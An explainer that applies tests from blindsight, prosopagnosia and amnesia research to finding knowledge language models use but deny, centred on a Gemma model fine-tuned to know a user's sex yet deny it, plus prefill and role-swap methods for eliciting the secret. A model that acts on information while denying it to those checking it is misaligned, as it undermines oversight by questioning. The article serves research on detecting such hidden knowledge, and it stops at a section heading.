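# Using tests from blindsight and covert recognition research to find knowledge that AI models use but deny

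## What does it mean to use knowledge while denying it?

Some people with brain damage respond correctly to things they sincerely say they cannot see, recognise or remember. Psychologists have studied such patients for more than half a century and have developed tests that detect information from its effects on what a person does, rather than from what the person says. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can show a similar mismatch. A fact can affect the text a model writes, yet the model denies knowing it when asked. Since 2025, researchers have begun to apply the psychologists' tests to models, partly for safety, because people who check a model by questioning it need to know how far they can trust its denials.

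One patient, known as D.B., was blind to everything left of centre after brain surgery. In the early 1970s the Oxford psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed lights in the blind region and told D.B. to reach for where he guessed each one had been. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, he reached to roughly the right spot, most clearly when the light was large. He denied seeing anything there. Scientific American's *Subconscious Sight* reports that the results astonished D.B., who had thought his guesses were random.

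The other case uses Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of it on replies that suit a female user and another on replies that suit a male user. For example, the training replies to the same question about daily iron intake give 18 mg for the female user and 8 mg for the male user. After training, the "female" copy answers as though the user were a woman. But when a user asks, "just between us", what their gender is, it replies that it has no information about that and cannot work it out from the conversation.

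Both cases contain a denial, which here means a statement by a person or a model that they lack some piece of information, whether or not they are lying. The cause of the statement is an open question, and it may well differ between D.B. and Gemma.

### How a language model arrives at a reply

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes for psychologists how a language model generates text. The program splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes these through several dozen layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text. A mechanism called attention lets the activations at one position draw on those at all earlier positions but not later ones, so the last position can hold a good deal of information about everything before it. The model uses the final layer's activations at that last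 position to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

So the model produces both the advice about iron and the reply about the user's sex by the same procedure, run on different text. A fact that shifts the probabilities in one kind of text need not shift them in the other. Because the procedure runs on a computer, researchers can also record any activation, replace it and put it back, which nobody can do with the activity in D.B.'s brain.

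What the layers compute depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set by training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as dialogues of the kind its developers want. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to deliberately give a model a known trait, such as a secret. The result is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Because the researchers know the truth about the trait, they can score a detection method against it. Model organisms are somewhat artificial, however, and Cywiński's team concede that a secret from a single short training run may be represented differently in the model from one that arises in the long, multi-stage training of a real product.

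### Direct and indirect tests

Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988), in *Measures of Memory*, sort memory tests by their instructions. In a direct test, the experimenter asks about an earlier event, such as which words were on a list the subject read. In an indirect test, the experimenter only sets a task, such as turning three letters into a word, and never mentions the list. People who have read the list complete the letters with its words more often than people who have not, and the size of that difference is the measure of memory. An indirect test therefore needs a comparison with subjects who lack the relevant experience, or with items that were not part of it.

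The distinction applies to any kind of information. In a direct test, the tester asks for the information or asks whether the subject has it. In an indirect test, the tester sets some other task and checks whether the information influences the response. "What is my gender?" is a direct test, and the iron question is an indirect one. D.B.'s case is a little different because both of his tests were direct. Researchers asked him whether he saw a light in one test and where it was in the other. Psychologists call any difference in results between two tests of the same information a dissociation. The comparison is cleanest when the two tests differ only in their instructions, a requirement stated in *Unconscious processing under interocular suppression*.

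Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork preferred "direct" and "indirect" to the more popular "explicit" and "implicit" because "direct" and "indirect" describe tasks and require very few assumptions about the mental states of whoever performs them. The same terms can therefore describe tasks given to a language model.

### Decodable, producible, used, reported

Finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes the information a system contains from the information it uses and the information available to it when it assesses itself. A fourth category, information that the system can be led to put into words, is useful for testing.

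Information is *decodable* if a researcher can read it off the model's activations. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier that learns from examples which patterns of activation go with, say, true and false statements. Agolli cites a comparison by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe separated one model's right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored only 0.74. However, a probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later computation reads.

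Knowledge is *producible* if the model will output it under some condition, perhaps after a hint or in a multiple-choice question. The idea goes back to Tulving and Pearlstone, who in 1966 distinguished what is available in a person's memory from what the person can access. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) applies this distinction to models. When given a definition of the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. Models recognise some words that they fail to produce, so such a failure does not necessarily mean that the model doesn't know the right word.

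A model uses information when that information affects what the model does. The way to test this is to change the information, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes. Showing that a probe can decode the information from the model's activations is a poor substitute for this test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activations into components and ranks them twice, by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how strongly disturbing them affects the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the components that the probe relies on have little influence on the choice.

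Last, information is *reported* if the model states it in answer to a direct question. A report can be correct for the wrong reason. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about equally well, which suggests that they come from a general idea of what language models are like.

Most combinations of the four can occur. A model might recite a fact on request without having used it in its advice. Confidence is harder to classify. Agolli cites one study in which a model's internal confidence drives its decisions not to answer, and another in which models' stated confidence does not guide those decisions. In the Gemma copies, the user's sex is used, producible with some effort, and partly decodable, but not reported. A claim that a model uses what it denies needs evidence of the use as well as the denial, and neither a probe nor a correct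 guess provides that evidence alone.

### Five explanations of a denial

Weiskrantz named D.B.'s condition blindsight, and it became famous because it raises a puzzle about consciousness. Most theorists hold that these patients discriminate objects without any awareness of them, while a minority hold that they have faint conscious vision and do not acknowledge it. We can ask why a patient or a model makes a particular denial without settling that dispute. The explanations below differ on what the subject's responses depend on, so they predict different responses.

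The reporting process may be unable to reach the information, which is the standard reading of blindsight. Augusto (2011), in *Unconscious knowledge*, gives the example of a patient who correctly identifies a cross when forced to guess but cannot form the thought "I see a cross". Something comparable does happen in models. Laubrock trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including negated statements, and they succeeded almost perfectly in every model. Yet several models that had only been pretrained did not use this information in their answers, and later training fixed this. If this explanation is right, the subject's yes-or-no answers should not depend on the information, so the subject should say "no" just as often when the light is on as when it is off. Rewards and reassurance should not make the answers more accurate, but other tests should still find the information.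 Agolli argues that a model could rely on signals about its own reasoning that its self-assessment cannot reach, but grants that present findings do not establish this for any current system.

The model may instead be withholding information that it would reveal if something did not suppress it. This requires no motive, only training that favours silence. Whether the model reveals a withheld fact should depend on who is asking and the consequences of answering, and the fact should surface once a test bypasses the suppression. Cywiński's team tried this by writing the opening words of the model's reply for it ("My secret is:") and, separately, by having it write the user's lines instead of its own. With either method, a second model that read the results guessed the user's sex correctly more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A subject that is withholding may also do *worse*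 than chance when it must choose between options, because it steers away from the right one, an effect that ignorance does not produce. Suppression does not always fully explain the denial, though. *Strangers to Themselves* finds that suppression is real but local, and that removing it did not give the models accurate knowledge of themselves.

A subject who denies seeing a light may have some evidence of it but require more before saying yes. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, separates the subject's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how far the average evidence with a light exceeds the average without one, and the criterion is how much evidence the subject requires to say yes. Suppose the evidence averages 0 without a light and 1.5 with one, measured in standard deviations, and the subject says yes only above 3. The subject will then report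 about 7% of the lights. If the same subject must instead choose which of two moments contained the light, the criterion no longer matters, because the subject only has to pick the moment with more evidence. That choice will be right about 86% of the time.

Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that the patients' denials in general are explained by a high criterion, meaning that they say yes only on strong evidence. Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, had considered that objection answered. The explanation predicts that the rare yeses will fall mostly on trials where the light was present, and that encouraging the subject to say yes on weaker evidence will produce more of them. But a high criterion cannot reverse the order in which the evidence ranks the cases. Laubrock found such a reversal when testing whether models could tell if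 a human or an AI had written various German texts. The models' answers often ranked the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts, which a bias towards answering "human" would not produce by itself.

A denial can also be a stock phrase, unconnected with the model's state. Chatbots learn set replies to certain kinds of question, and the Gemma copies' training included 150 refusals to users who asked for their own gender. A model can produce such a refusal without using the secret. Cywiński's team make this point, and they found internal traces of the secret in only a fraction of replies to direct questions. If the denial is a stock phrase, a model with nothing to hide should give it in the same words, and the information should reappear once the question's format no longer prompts the phrase. *Strangers to Themselves* reports a result that fits this account well. Making models choose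 between two options recovered information only in cases where they had answered open questions with denials.

The 90% figure for Gemma is about as consistent with a stock phrase as with withholding. To distinguish the two, one could ask the model about other personal details it has no information on, such as the user's age. A stock phrase should appear there too, whereas a model that is withholding should deny knowledge more often when it has the information.

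The remaining possibility is that the subject lacks the information and something else guided the behaviour. For example, light from D.B.'s targets might have scattered into the working part of his visual field. If so, patients should also detect a light that falls on the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Weiskrantz reports that they do not, although they detect such a light in the blind field around that spot. A model might have been guided by a clue in the wording of the question, or by a writing habit that would have produced the same advice for anybody. If this explanation is right, the behaviour should stay the same when only the information changes.

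On 400 two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's sex, the original Gemma model scored at or near chance, while the fine-tuned copies did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the user's sex. The questions range well beyond advice, which makes it less likely that the copies only picked up a style of advice from 500 training replies without learning the user's sex. One question asks which pair of sex chromosomes the user has, which is close to asking directly for the user's sex, the fact the model says it does not know.

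## What did psychologists find in patients, and with which tests?

The tests that can distinguish between these explanations come from research on people with damage to the visual cortex, people who can no longer recognise faces, and people with amnesia. In each group, some patients fail a direct test but do better on another test of the same information, with results ranging from barely above chance to as good as those of healthy people. Others show no improvement on the second test.

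### Blindsight

The visual cortex on each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, so a stroke or wound on one side can blind a person to half of every scene even though both eyes work. According to *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022), the first hints that this blindness is incomplete came from war veterans, some of whom could detect moving objects in the blind half but not stationary ones. Researchers later removed the visual cortex of monkeys and found that the animals could still tell stimuli apart by orientation, brightness and contrast. This was puzzling because people with similar damage said they saw nothing.

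In the early 1970s, psychologists began to give patients the kinds of test used on the monkeys, which had shown what they could detect by acting rather than describing it. Pöppel, Held and Frost (1973) flashed a light in the blind area and told patients to move their eyes to where it had been. The patients moved their eyes towards lights that they denied seeing.

When Weiskrantz and his colleagues gave D.B. this task, his eye movements matched the positions of the lights only weakly. His reaching was much more accurate, so researchers who recorded only his eyes would have underestimated how well he could locate a light. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the forced choices they gave him next, in which he had to pick one of several options and could not answer "I don't know". D.B. had to say whether a figure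 was an X or an O, or whether a line was horizontal or vertical. He scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, and did better with larger figures.

A forced choice doesn't show how the information reached the patient. One possible route was stray light, which the test on the natural blind spot ruled out. Patients might also have moved their eyes and brought the target into the seeing half of the field, so later experimenters recorded eye position throughout. A small patch of visual cortex may also survive. Fendrich and colleagues found a patient who detected stimuli without awareness in one region of the blind area, about one degree across, but not in the area around it.

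Weiskrantz doubts that such islands explain blindsight in general. His main evidence is a patient, G.Y., who lost most of his left visual cortex in a road accident at age eight. G.Y. could follow a moving target with his hand, along straight and curved paths, anywhere in the blind half of his visual field. He would need a great many islands to do this, and a fine-grained test of his vision found none.

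A patient who says "I'm just guessing" about a whole session may still have noticed something on some trials, so Weiskrantz and his colleagues gave G.Y. four keys. He used one pair to report which way a spot had moved, guessing if necessary, and the other to report whether he had any experience of it, however slight. When they lowered the contrast between the spot and its background, G.Y. reported awareness on far fewer trials, but his answers about direction stayed accurate, even on trials where he reported no awareness.

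This two-part design also works without language. Cowey and Stoerig studied monkeys that lacked visual cortex on one side but could still locate lights in the blind half of their visual field very well. They trained the monkeys to press a separate panel when no light appeared, using only the seeing half for this training. When a light then appeared in the blind half, the monkeys consistently pressed the "no light" panel.

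Patients are often uncomfortable guessing about what they say they cannot see, and researchers have developed indirect tests that require no guessing. In one that Weiskrantz describes, the patient presses a key on seeing a light in the good half of the visual field. The patient presses it later if another light has just appeared in the blind half, although nobody has asked about that light. Patients' pupils also respond to patterns and colours in the blind half, even when the total amount of light stays the same.

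Patients can use the information only in limited ways. Derrien and colleagues describe a task in which G.Y. had to give the opposite of the correct answer, such as "right" for an arrow that pointed left. He could give the correct answer without awareness, but he could not reliably give the opposite one. Patients also need prompting before they react to the information, and in everyday life they behave as if they were blind on the affected side.

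Only a minority of patients with damage to the visual cortex show blindsight, and the true rate is unknown. Weiskrantz suggests several reasons why more patients don't show it. The damage usually spreads to neighbouring areas that might otherwise have supported blindsight, the sessions are long and tiring, and the choice of stimulus can greatly affect the results. The patient G.Y. scored at chance with a patch of light that works well for normal vision, but almost perfectly when the light came on slightly more abruptly. A negative result with a single stimulus is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

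The opposite mismatch may also exist. Derrien and colleagues report that half of one group of patients could say fairly accurately when they *felt* something in the blind area, but performed at chance in forced choices about it. This finding is contested, but if it is correct, a forced choice is not always more sensitive than asking patients directly.

### Covert recognition of faces

Prosopagnosia is the inability to recognise familiar faces. When brain damage causes it, patients can often still recognise people by voice or name and say a good deal about them, so they have not forgotten who these people are. In the 1980s, psychologists found signs of covert recognition in some of these patients, who responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar faces even though none of the faces seemed familiar to them.

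Some of the earliest evidence came from skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Bauer (1984) showed a patient a familiar face and read out several names, one of them correct. He borrowed the design from the Concealed Information Test, a forensic test that looks for a stronger response to the true detail than to plausible decoys. Tranel and Damasio (1985) instead mixed familiar faces with unfamiliar ones. The wrong names and unfamiliar faces are controls because they show how strongly the patient's skin responds to any name or face. *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images* (Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton, 2024) cites both studies as evidence that skin conductance can reflect familiarity without conscious recognition.

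Another test measures savings, which means relearning something once known faster than learning something new. The experimenter shows the patient photographs of famous people and teaches a name for each. Some names are correct and others belong to someone else, such as "Harrison Ford" for Robert Redford's face. Farah reports in *Visual Agnosia* that some patients learn the correct pairs in fewer trials. De Haan, Young and Newcombe (1987) found this in a patient, PH, even with faces he had failed to identify beforehand. All the faces and names are famous, so familiarity alone cannot explain the difference, and the patient must retain something about whose face it is.

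De Haan and his colleagues also measured PH's reaction times. When he had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, he was faster with faces he used to know, as healthy people are. In another task he sorted printed names into actors and politicians as fast as he could while ignoring a photograph of a face. He was slower to sort an actor's name when it appeared with a politician's face than when it appeared with no photograph. Healthy people show the same interference. Yet PH was very poor at sorting the faces themselves into actors and politicians. In other experiments, the face appeared before the name and still affected the response. This effect of earlier exposure to one item on the response to another is called priming.

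It is less certain that these patients know nothing about the faces when asked directly. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Viewpoint*, collected the scores of ten severely affected patients who had to pick which of two faces was familiar. The scores ranged from 44% to 75% and averaged 55.5%, which is significantly above chance (50%), though only on a one-tailed test. One patient, NR, scored far higher than the rest, but the other nine still average about 53%.

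This evidence is thin, but it does show that the original studies were too small to detect such a slight ability. One patient, Emma, got 19 of 36 pairs right, and the researchers concluded that she was at chance. If her true rate was 55.5%, she would have needed about 500 pairs to have an 80% chance of scoring significantly above 50%.

The wording of the question can matter more than the number of trials. Greve and Bauer (1990) showed a patient some strangers' faces and later paired each with a new face. When asked which face in each pair had appeared before, the patient was right 53% of the time, not significantly better than chance. When asked which face they preferred, the patient chose the earlier one about 70% of the time. People tend to like things they have encountered before, so asking about preference tests memory indirectly. Stone and Valentine suggest that patients who have to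 guess which face is familiar may pick the one they like better. That would explain why patients do slightly better than chance on the direct question and clearly better on the indirect one.

### Provoked recognition

In a few patients, the right prompt has turned covert recognition into conscious recognition. Pitcher and colleagues describe the first case, in which Sergent and Poncet studied a patient called PV. PV looked at eight famous faces at once and could name none of them. The researchers then told her that all eight people had the same profession. She said that they were politicians, named seven of them and gave biographical details for the eighth. She said these were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years.

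The prompt worked again with a set of actors but failed with singers and television personalities. When PV then saw the faces one at a time, she recognised none of them, including those she had just named. Three later patients, PH, PC and ET, also recognised faces in some categories but not others. PH could still name individual faces shortly after seeing the group, but two months later he recognised none.

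Pitcher and colleagues tried something similar using several photographs of one person. Their patient, Herschel, saw photographs of ten celebrities and ten strangers, first one at a time and then with six photographs of the same person together. The researchers ran the experiment twice, changing some of the celebrities. In 12 cases, Herschel did not recognise a celebrity from any of the single photographs, and in four of these he then identified the person from the group. For example, in the first session, only days after King Charles's accession, he did not recognise the King in any of the single photographs but recognised him in the group.

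Herschel never claimed to recognise a stranger, which makes lucky guessing unlikely. But each single photograph stayed on the screen for three seconds, whereas the groups stayed until he had answered. The experimenter also told him that all six photographs in a group showed the same person. The extra time and the hint may account for some of the improvement.

Other patients have shown no covert recognition. In *Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia*, Fox, Iaria and colleagues (2013) could test only two of their three patients for it, and neither showed any. In one test, patients chose which of two faces belonged to a person the experimenter named, and in the other they sorted faces into actors and politicians. Both tests are direct, so the results do not show whether measures of skin conductance, relearning or interference would have found covert recognition.

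Brain scans suggest that patients had some covert knowledge for the tests to find. Activity in the regions that respond to faces usually drops when the same face appears twice and stays high when the second face is a different person. All three of Fox's patients showed this difference in at least one surviving region, so their brains registered a change of identity, but the patients could not use this to recognise anybody. The studies have included too few patients, and used tests that differ too much, to show what share of people with prosopagnosia have covert recognition.

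### Amnesia

People with amnesia may reason and converse normally but forget new experiences within minutes. Warrington and Weiskrantz showed such patients words and pictures, and later asked them to identify incomplete versions. The patients did better with items they had seen before, although they seemed not to remember doing the task.

Graf, Squire and Mandler (1984) found that success with such fragments depends on the instruction. Patients and healthy people read a list of words and later saw the first three letters of each, such as CHA for CHAIR. When the experimenters told them to use the letters to remember a word from the list, the patients did worse than the healthy people. When the experimenters told them to complete the letters with the first word that came to mind, the patients produced words from the list about as often as the healthy people. The experimenters used letters from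 words that were not on the list as a baseline.

The list and the letters were the same under both instructions, so the difference must come from what people were trying to do. Probably only the healthy people could add deliberate recollection to whatever the letters brought to mind. This comparison is better controlled than most in blindsight and prosopagnosia research, where the direct and indirect tests often differ in difficulty and in the response they require.

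Reber and Squire (1999) cite two studies in which amnesic patients had intact priming but recognised earlier items no better than chance. This is hard to explain if the patients have a single weak memory that is just easier to reveal by completing words, because that memory should also help them a little to recognise the words they have read. The finding is a good reason to think that priming and recognition rely on at least partly different processes.

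### Separate systems, a cut connection or a damaged one

Psychologists have proposed three main kinds of explanation for these dissociations. One is that the brain has two systems that do related work, only one of which supports conscious reports. Bauer suggested that, for faces, a lower route through the visual brain normally provides conscious recognition and an upper route produces only an emotional response. When the lower route is damaged, the patient's skin still responds to a familiar face, but the patient doesn't recognise it.

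The anatomy supports an explanation of this kind for blindsight. Several pathways from the eye bypass the main visual cortex and reach other visual areas. Derrien and colleagues cite a study of 17 patients with damage to the main visual cortex, in which all those with blindsight had an intact connection from a relay station deep in the brain to an area that processes motion. In monkeys, shutting down part of another such pathway makes blindsight worse.

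The oldest explanation for covert face recognition is that the face system works normally but has lost its connection to whatever produces awareness. De Haan, Bauer and Greve proposed a model of this kind in 1992. Tranel and Damasio similarly suggested that an intact memory of the face can no longer activate the person's name, voice and other associations elsewhere in the brain.

According to Pitcher and colleagues, provoked recognition is a serious problem for such accounts. If the connection were completely cut, telling PV that eight people shared a profession could not have restored it. A weakened connection is a better explanation. In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues built a computer model in which units for known faces activate units for known people. When they weakened the connections between these units, the model reproduced PH's results for priming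 and interference. A face still activated the unit for the right person, but too weakly to pass the threshold for recognition, and this weak activity could influence responses to names.

The third explanation is that the face system itself is damaged, and what remains is good enough for the indirect tests but not for the direct ones. Farah, who favours this view, points out that the two kinds of test may require information of different quality. Naming a face requires much better information than showing a small advantage in learning.

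Wallace and Farah (1992), in *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations*, showed that savings, or faster relearning, do not require an intact memory that is inaccessible to consciousness. They taught healthy people names for a set of faces, let them forget the names over six months and then taught them again. These people also learned the old pairs faster, although their memories had presumably faded in the ordinary way rather than remaining intact but inaccessible.

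### Covert recognition in a damaged network

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, tested the third explanation with a small artificial neural network, which is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which determines how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. One group of units represented faces, another names, and a third facts about people, such as their occupation. Each face was a pattern of activity in the face units.

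The researchers trained the network by adjusting its weights until each face pattern produced the right facts and name, and each name produced the right facts and face. Activity flows in both directions between the groups, so the network takes time to settle into a stable state after a pattern arrives. The researchers then damaged the part that represented faces and gave the network versions of the patients' tests.

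At some levels of damage, the network produced the name or occupation that went with a face poorly or only at chance. Yet when training resumed, it relearned the correct pairs of faces and names faster than it learned new pairs. Its face units settled faster for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones. A face shown with a name also helped or hindered the network's judgement about the name, depending on whether the two people had the same occupation. The network had no separate system for unconscious recognition, and the damage had not disconnected an intact face system from the rest.

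This happens because the damaged network's surviving weights are still part of a set that training adjusted to link the face and the name. A network that never learned the face also cannot name it, but its weights are random with respect to that face and name.

A made-up example with a single name unit shows how the surviving weights can help. The unit switches on when its input reaches 1.0, and training has given it ten connections from the units for one face, each with a weight of 0.12. When the face appears, the name unit receives 1.2 and switches on. If damage removes five of the connections, it receives only 0.6 and stays off, so the network fails to name the face. But 0.6 is still more than the input from a face the network never learned, which is about 0.

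If each round of training adds 0.1 to the input, the old pair needs four rounds to reach 1.0 and a new pair needs ten. The difference is the savings. The 0.6 can also help the unit reach 1.0 sooner when a second source, such as a printed name, starts to activate it. Something similar might explain provoked recognition. If being told that all the faces are politicians adds another 0.4, the name unit switches on, then switches off again once the hint is gone.

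In the simulation, each face and name is a pattern across many units, but the principle is the same. Hinton and his colleagues had already shown in the 1980s that damaged networks relearn old associations unusually fast. Farah concludes that as damage increases, a network will pass through a range where it has almost lost the ability to name faces but still does well on the indirect tests.

The simulation weakens a common inference in psychology, that the selective loss of an ability shows the brain has a separate system for it. Farah argues in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* that this inference usually assumes the undamaged parts keep working as before. That assumption can fail in a network whose parts constantly influence one another, where damage in one place can produce a pattern that looks like the loss of a separate system. The same caution applies to language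 models, which also store what they learn in weights. A model that fails to state a fact but relearns it quickly does not necessarily contain an intact copy of the fact that it is unable to report.

Stone and Valentine point out that neither Farah's simulation nor the model by Burton and colleagues clearly reproduces patients' above-chance performance at choosing the familiar face from a pair. Farah's network settles at similar speeds for familiar and unfamiliar faces at levels of damage where other covert effects persist. In Burton's model, the decision process has no access to activity below the threshold, so that activity cannot guide a forced choice.

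Some evidence from patients also seems to conflict with Farah's account, which predicts that the early stages of face perception will always be impaired. Bobes and colleagues recorded the brain activity of a patient called FE while he looked at pairs of face photographs with different expressions. He was poor at saying whether the two showed the same person, but his brain responded differently to matching and non-matching pairs, and did so as quickly as healthy people's brains. The researchers concluded that his early face perception was normal. Stone and Valentine doubt this because one early component of FE's brain response was unusually large, which suggests that his perception was not entirely normal.

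The same covert effect can also have different causes in different patients. Emma, the patient who got 19 of 36 pairs right, had a degenerative disease that was destroying her knowledge of people, so she had trouble with names and voices as well as faces. When Sperber and Spinnler first tested her, she still learned correct pairs of faces and names faster than incorrect ones, but she lost this advantage as the disease progressed. We therefore cannot tell from savings alone whether a patient's perception of faces is damaged or the knowledge that faces normally call up.

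It would be evidence against both models if somebody with only moderate prosopagnosia showed no covert recognition on any test. Stone and Valentine knew of no such case in 2003. Fox's two patients are not clear cases, even though one could still recognise some family members, because neither took the relearning or interference tests, on which the models predict they would succeed.

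## When does a gap between behaviour and report show hidden knowledge?

A patient who requires strong evidence before saying yes may deny seeing a light and still point to it. Before concluding that the gap between pointing and reporting shows hidden knowledge, a tester has to work out how large a gap this reluctance alone would produce and check whether the real gap is larger.

### How large a gap to expect

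Signal detection theory treats the evidence on each trial as a number that varies at random. When there is no stimulus, the numbers follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A stimulus raises the average by d′ ("d prime"), the subject's sensitivity, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Saying yes when there is a stimulus is a hit, and saying yes when there is none is a false alarm.

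Nobody can observe the curves, but the two rates are enough to recover d′. The formula, which appears in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell curve that has that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645. The usual measure of the criterion, c, is minus the average of the same two z values. It is 0 for a subject who favours neither answer and positive for one who leans towards "no".

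Suppose a subject says yes on 5% of trials with a stimulus and on 1% of trials without one. Then d′ is −1.645 − (−2.326), or about 0.68, and c is about 2, which is a very strong bias towards saying no.

Now the same subject has to choose which of two moments contained the stimulus, and picks the one with the larger number. The difference between the numbers averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent numbers add. The proportion of correct choices is therefore Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 0.68, this is about 68%.

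This subject's score of 68% for picking the right moment follows from the yes-or-no answers and can be explained without a hidden channel. The subject would still look like a blindsight patient, because it denies 19 stimuli out of 20 yet picks the right moment about two times in three. A score of 90% would not follow from those answers, because it requires a d′ of about 1.81. With that sensitivity and 1% false alarms, the subject should have said yes to about 30% of the stimuli instead of 5%.

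In *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013) showed healthy volunteers a tilted bar and disrupted their visual cortex with a magnetic pulse a tenth of a second later. As in earlier studies, the results looked like blindsight, because the volunteers correctly judged bars they said they had not seen. But when the researchers calculated sensitivity (d′) for judging the bar and for reporting whether it was seen, they found no real gap between the two in any of three experiments.

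The calculation applies equally to a chatbot that has learned to be reluctant to claim knowledge, but it needs a false-alarm rate, which is how often the model claims information it lacks. Without that rate, a tester cannot tell whether the model denies information it has because of low sensitivity or a high criterion.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula's prediction depends heavily on the assumption that the evidence varies equally with and without a stimulus, which a single pair of rates can't test. If the standard deviation with a stimulus is 0.5 instead of 1, the same rates of 5% and 1% predict a forced-choice score of 91%, still with no hidden channel. If it is 1.41, they predict 50%, which is chance.

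The remedy is to measure hit and false-alarm rates at several criteria, for example by asking how confident the subject is or by changing how often the stimulus appears. Plotting one rate against the other gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose shape shows whether the spreads differ.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. A subject with a 1% rate makes an average of two false alarms in 200 trials without a stimulus. If the subject makes only one, the estimate of d′ rises to 0.93 and the predicted forced-choice score rises to about 75%. If the subject makes five, the estimate falls to 0.32 and the predicted score falls to 59%.

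The criterion also has to stay constant from trial to trial. If it drifts, the yes-or-no answers become noisier and d′ comes out too low. Drift matters much less in a choice between two moments, because that choice doesn't depend on a criterion.

Finally, both tasks must draw on the same evidence. Whether something appeared and whether it was horizontal or vertical are different questions, and the √2 formula does not relate performance on one to performance on the other. Phillips also cites a review by Yeshurun and colleagues that found little reason to trust the formula in general, even for matched tasks. A careful tester will therefore check the formula on a case where nobody thinks knowledge is hidden, such as the patient's good visual field or a fact that a language model readily reports knowing.

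### Blindsight under the same calculation

In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey gave the patient G.Y. yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks with moving and stationary targets. His criterion was about 2 in the yes-or-no task, as in the example above, and about 0 in the forced-choice task. This supports Phillips's view that G.Y.'s denials come from a high criterion. With moving targets, his sensitivity matched across the two tasks, so the criterion accounted for the whole gap between behaviour and report.

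It did not explain the results for stationary targets, where G.Y.'s forced-choice sensitivity was higher than his yes-or-no answers predicted, even after the √2 correction. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, a reply to Phillips, Michel and Lau point out that Azzopardi and Cowey used full ROC curves, so unequal spreads do not explain the difference. They also note that the formula held in G.Y.'s good visual field, which makes its failure hard to attribute to a general fault in the mathematics.

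It also occurs in monkeys. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, tried to improve on Cowey and Stoerig's experiment, in which monkeys pressed a "no light" panel. Cowey and Stoerig had run their two tasks months apart and with different displays. They had also kept the panel visible throughout the yes-or-no task, and monkeys with this damage tend to look first at whatever stands out in their good visual field.

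Yoshida and Isa trained two monkeys to look at a target for a reward and then removed the visual cortex on one side. In the forced-choice task, the target always appeared in one of two places. In the yes-or-no task, it appeared on only some trials, and on the others the monkey had to hold its gaze still. The targets were identical, and the monkeys did both tasks in the same session.

In the damaged half of the visual field, the monkeys chose the right place 94% and 92% of the time. After a correction for guessing, these scores predict that they would look at 88% and 85% of the targets in the yes-or-no task, but they looked at only 51% and 58%. With very faint targets in the good half, the monkeys did about as well in the yes-or-no task as their forced choices predicted.

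The researchers then varied how often the target appeared, which raised and lowered the monkeys' criteria, and plotted ROC curves. Sensitivity was still higher in the forced choice, but only for the damaged half. The monkeys leaned slightly towards "yes" there, so reluctance to say yes can't explain the difference.

It is less clear what these monkeys have in common with G.Y. A monkey answers "yes" to get juice, as Yoshida and Isa acknowledge, whereas G.Y. was describing his experience. G.Y. stopped leaning towards "no" when Azzopardi let him guess whether a target was there.

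Azzopardi and Cowey themselves later proposed that a drifting criterion could explain G.Y.'s results, and found patterns in the order of his answers consistent with this. Phillips adopts this explanation. If the criterion varies with a standard deviation of s, the yes-or-no d′ shrinks by a factor of √(1 + s²). To make a true d′ of 1.81 look like 0.68, s would have to be about 2.5, which is more than the distance between the two curves. A smaller gap would require far less drift.

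Michel and Lau ask why the criterion should drift only for stationary targets. They suggest that G.Y. has some conscious experience of movement but none of stationary targets, so he has something to anchor his criterion to only when the target moves. Phillips suggests that G.Y. lacks a store of past experiences that would steady his judgement. This could explain why only stationary targets are affected if patients use movement in the blind field in everyday life, but Michel and Lau know of no evidence that they do.

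### Does a finer scale make blindsight disappear?

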